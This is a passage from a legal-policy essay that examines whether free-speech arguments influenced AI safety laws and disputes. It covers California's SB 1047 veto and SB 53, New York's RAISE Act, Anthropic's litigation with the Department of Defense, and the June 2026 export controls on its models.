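In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with the argument that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Since he was willing to discuss the limits of state power, he could easily have added a sentence about speech if it had mattered to him.

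His main complaint was also at odds with the speech argument. Rinehart and Chamber of Progress thought the bill restricted the making of AI models too much, whereas Newsom worried that it did not cover some dangerous models. Fixing that would have brought more developers under regulation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He probably would not have asked for those if he had doubted that the state could regulate AI developers at all.

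Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how people use models was closer to what opponents such as Jeremy Howard and Anjney Midha had argued, but they had not based their case on a right to free speech.

### Did the argument move legislators?

Legislators don't seem to have amended the bill to avoid a free speech lawsuit. The two committee analyses discussed earlier contain no response to a speech objection, and some amendments made the bill easier to attack on First Amendment grounds by tightening the release clause, adding a duty to publish safety protocols and making injunctions easier to seek. One change, removing the ban on starting some training runs, would fit the theory that legislators were listening to the speech argument.

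Newsom does not seem to have avoided bills that raised speech issues either. In his veto message, he spoke approvingly of the year's proposals on misinformation and deepfakes, which were more open to a First Amendment objection than most of SB 1047.

Others also discussed the veto in terms of safety and economics. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported Newsom's worry about a false sense of security. CalChamber (2024) thanked him, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's position as a global hub at risk.

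A lobbyist or adviser may still have raised the First Amendment with Newsom in private. But Rinehart found that few of the bill's campaigners had heard of the argument, which suggests it had not spread far by the time Newsom was deciding.

### State laws after the veto

Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large AI developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, but SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's release clause, so they may release the model whatever the report contains.

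New York came closer to creating a test case. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows SB 53 and omits the ban.

A developer could still challenge either law as compelled speech, because both require companies to publish information. But neither law stops anyone from publishing weights, so a court could decide such a case without considering whether weights are speech.

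The same is true of two lawsuits by xAI. One challenges AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Judge Bernal found in March 2026 that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. The other challenges Colorado's AI law, which covers discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Neither law bans the training or release of a model.

Montana's legislators took the developers' side in 2025 by passing a Right to Compute Act, based on both property rights and free expression. Under the act, any government restriction on people's lawful use of their own computing resources must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. That resembles the strict scrutiny that Paradis wanted courts to apply to laws about language models. But a legislature can give people more protection than the Constitution does, so the act does not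 show that the First Amendment protects training. Even under Montana's test, a ban on releasing models that could cause mass casualties might be allowed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The speech argument came up again in 2026, in a case about military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After the company explained its position publicly, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence work. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, DC, because the department had acted under two statutes.

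Chamber of Progress, one of SB 1047's opponents, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, along with the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, the Cato Institute and an association of First Amendment lawyers. In the version they submitted in California on 17 June, the groups argued that Claude is "fundamentally expressive" because people at Anthropic choose its training data and train it to judge its own answers against a written set of principles (FIRE, 2026). They concluded that the model's values and safeguards are the company's expressive choices, so the government may not order their removal, just as it may not tell a newspaper what to print. The Cato Institute summarised an earlier version in the same terms (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic v. Department of War*).

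This argument differed from the one Chamber of Progress made in 2024, when it called SB 1047 a restraint on creating code. The groups did not cite *Bernstein*, *Junger* or *Corley*. They relied mainly on *Moody*, the social media case, and on a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that compared algorithms following human editorial directions to traditional media. Paradis and Barthold had made similar arguments about editing.

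If courts accepted the groups' argument, it would also affect laws like SB 1047, because a government that cannot order a company to remove safeguards might have trouble ordering it to add them. The groups quoted a law review article suggesting that a requirement to train models on particular principles could be compelled speech. SB 1047 would have left the choice of safeguards largely to developers, but a developer could have argued that the state was still overriding its judgement about what the model should refuse to do.

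The argument that safeguards are editorial choices works better for some safeguards than for others. A model's refusal to write something at least concerns text that a person would read. But the groups also gave the example of Claude choosing targets and launching missile strikes without human involvement. Restricting that mainly limits what the model does, so calling the restriction an editorial choice seems strained.

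Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled for Anthropic on 27 August without deciding whether Claude's design is speech. She held that the protected speech was what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said about the limits they wanted. Lin rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no speech, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a critic's business relationships. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public stance, but expressly left the company's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination undecided.

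A drug company punished for criticising the government could win for the same reason, even though a drug is not speech. EFF welcomed the decision in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) but acknowledged that Lin had not decided whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected.

Anthropic lost the related case in Washington. On 25 September, the federal appeals court there held that the defence secretary had not exceeded his powers under the other statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still pending in mid-November.

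Özden (2026) raised another possible argument in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, based on *303 Creative*, a case about a designer who did not want to make wedding websites for gay couples. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force her to create an expressive work with a message she rejected. The ruling depended on the websites being custom rather than ready-made, so Anthropic might have used it more easily for the special version of Claude it built for national security customers than for the one it sells to everyone. But the company would still have had to show that the model, or the work the Pentagon wanted from it, expressed a message.

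### The June 2026 export controls

The closest parallel to *Bernstein* began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

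Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The administration worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

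On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

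Like the rules in *Bernstein*, the order required a licence before foreigners could obtain the technology, rested on national security, and gave officials a great deal of discretion. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the Commerce Department had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but had applied it to nearly all foreign nationals without explaining which uses worried it. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". If a court first accepted that the models or their outputs were speech, "prior restraint" would therefore describe this order better than it described SB 1047, whose final version required no licence.

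But Bernstein wanted to publish source code for other scientists to read, while Anthropic was selling access to models whose weights stayed on its own servers. Apart from some of Anthropic's foreign employees, nobody affected by the order would have received the weights. A speech claim would have had to concern the models' answers, or users' right to receive them. American users might have had the best case, because they lost access even though the order was not aimed at them. The government could have answered that it had not told Anthropic to cut them off.

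Under the export rules, showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but showing object code does not. Source code's readability strengthens its claim to be speech in First Amendment cases, but it is also a reason to control its export, since a reader can learn how the technology works. The Harvard Law Review argued that if object code is exempt even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, then letting someone use a model should not count as exporting it.

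### Who raised a speech objection?

Most legal criticism was about whether the Commerce Department had authority to issue the order. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but that remote use of a model might not be an "export". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discussed the order's unusual breadth and the secrecy around it. Neither article contains a First Amendment argument.

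Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, came closest to making one in court. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, saying that losing the models had done it "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a federal judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction.

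MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion mainly claimed the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials". Congress has barred the president from using the emergency-powers statute to restrict such materials, a limit that broadly reflects First Amendment values.

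That argument had a weakness because the Commerce Department's letter cited the export-control statute, which has no identical limit. If Legion had won on it, the ruling would have rested on an act of Congress, so the court might not have needed to decide whether a model is speech under the Constitution. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on this point.

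Outside court, EFF described the export controls as an escalation of the administration's "war on Anthropic" and doubted the security reasons given for them. This accusation of retaliation, like the claim Anthropic won in California, does not depend on whether a model is speech. thezvi's newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026) discusses the First Amendment more generally, as a "hard tradeoff" for anyone who wants the government to regulate AI alignment in detail.

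The opponents who made the speech argument against SB 1047 do not appear to have used it against the export order, although they may have done so without attracting much notice. This is surprising, because the export order immediately restricted access to two models, while SB 1047 never took effect. Chamber of Progress signed the Pentagon brief five days after the Commerce Department's letter, but the brief's argument about Claude's design concerned only the supply-chain label.

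Anthropic had reasons not to follow Bernstein in challenging export controls in court. HSF Kramer reported that the company chose to work with the government instead. The controls lasted 18 days, whereas Bernstein waited more than four years for his appeals court ruling. Anthropic was also already suing the government over the Pentagon's label, and it publicly thanked the administration for trying to resolve the export dispute quickly.

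A speech claim would also have been awkward for Anthropic because of its policy views. Rozenshtein pointed out that Amodei had published an essay days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks. The letter did not offer the outside assessments or the protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions that Amodei wanted. But he accepted the basic power that SB 1047's release clause would have given California.

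In October 2026, an article in Lawfare described the administration's dealings with AI companies as a licensing system in practice. A company that delays or limits a release after talking to officials may never receive a formal order to challenge. Even a company that receives one may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did. Officials could therefore restrict releases for years without a court deciding whether the First Amendment applies.
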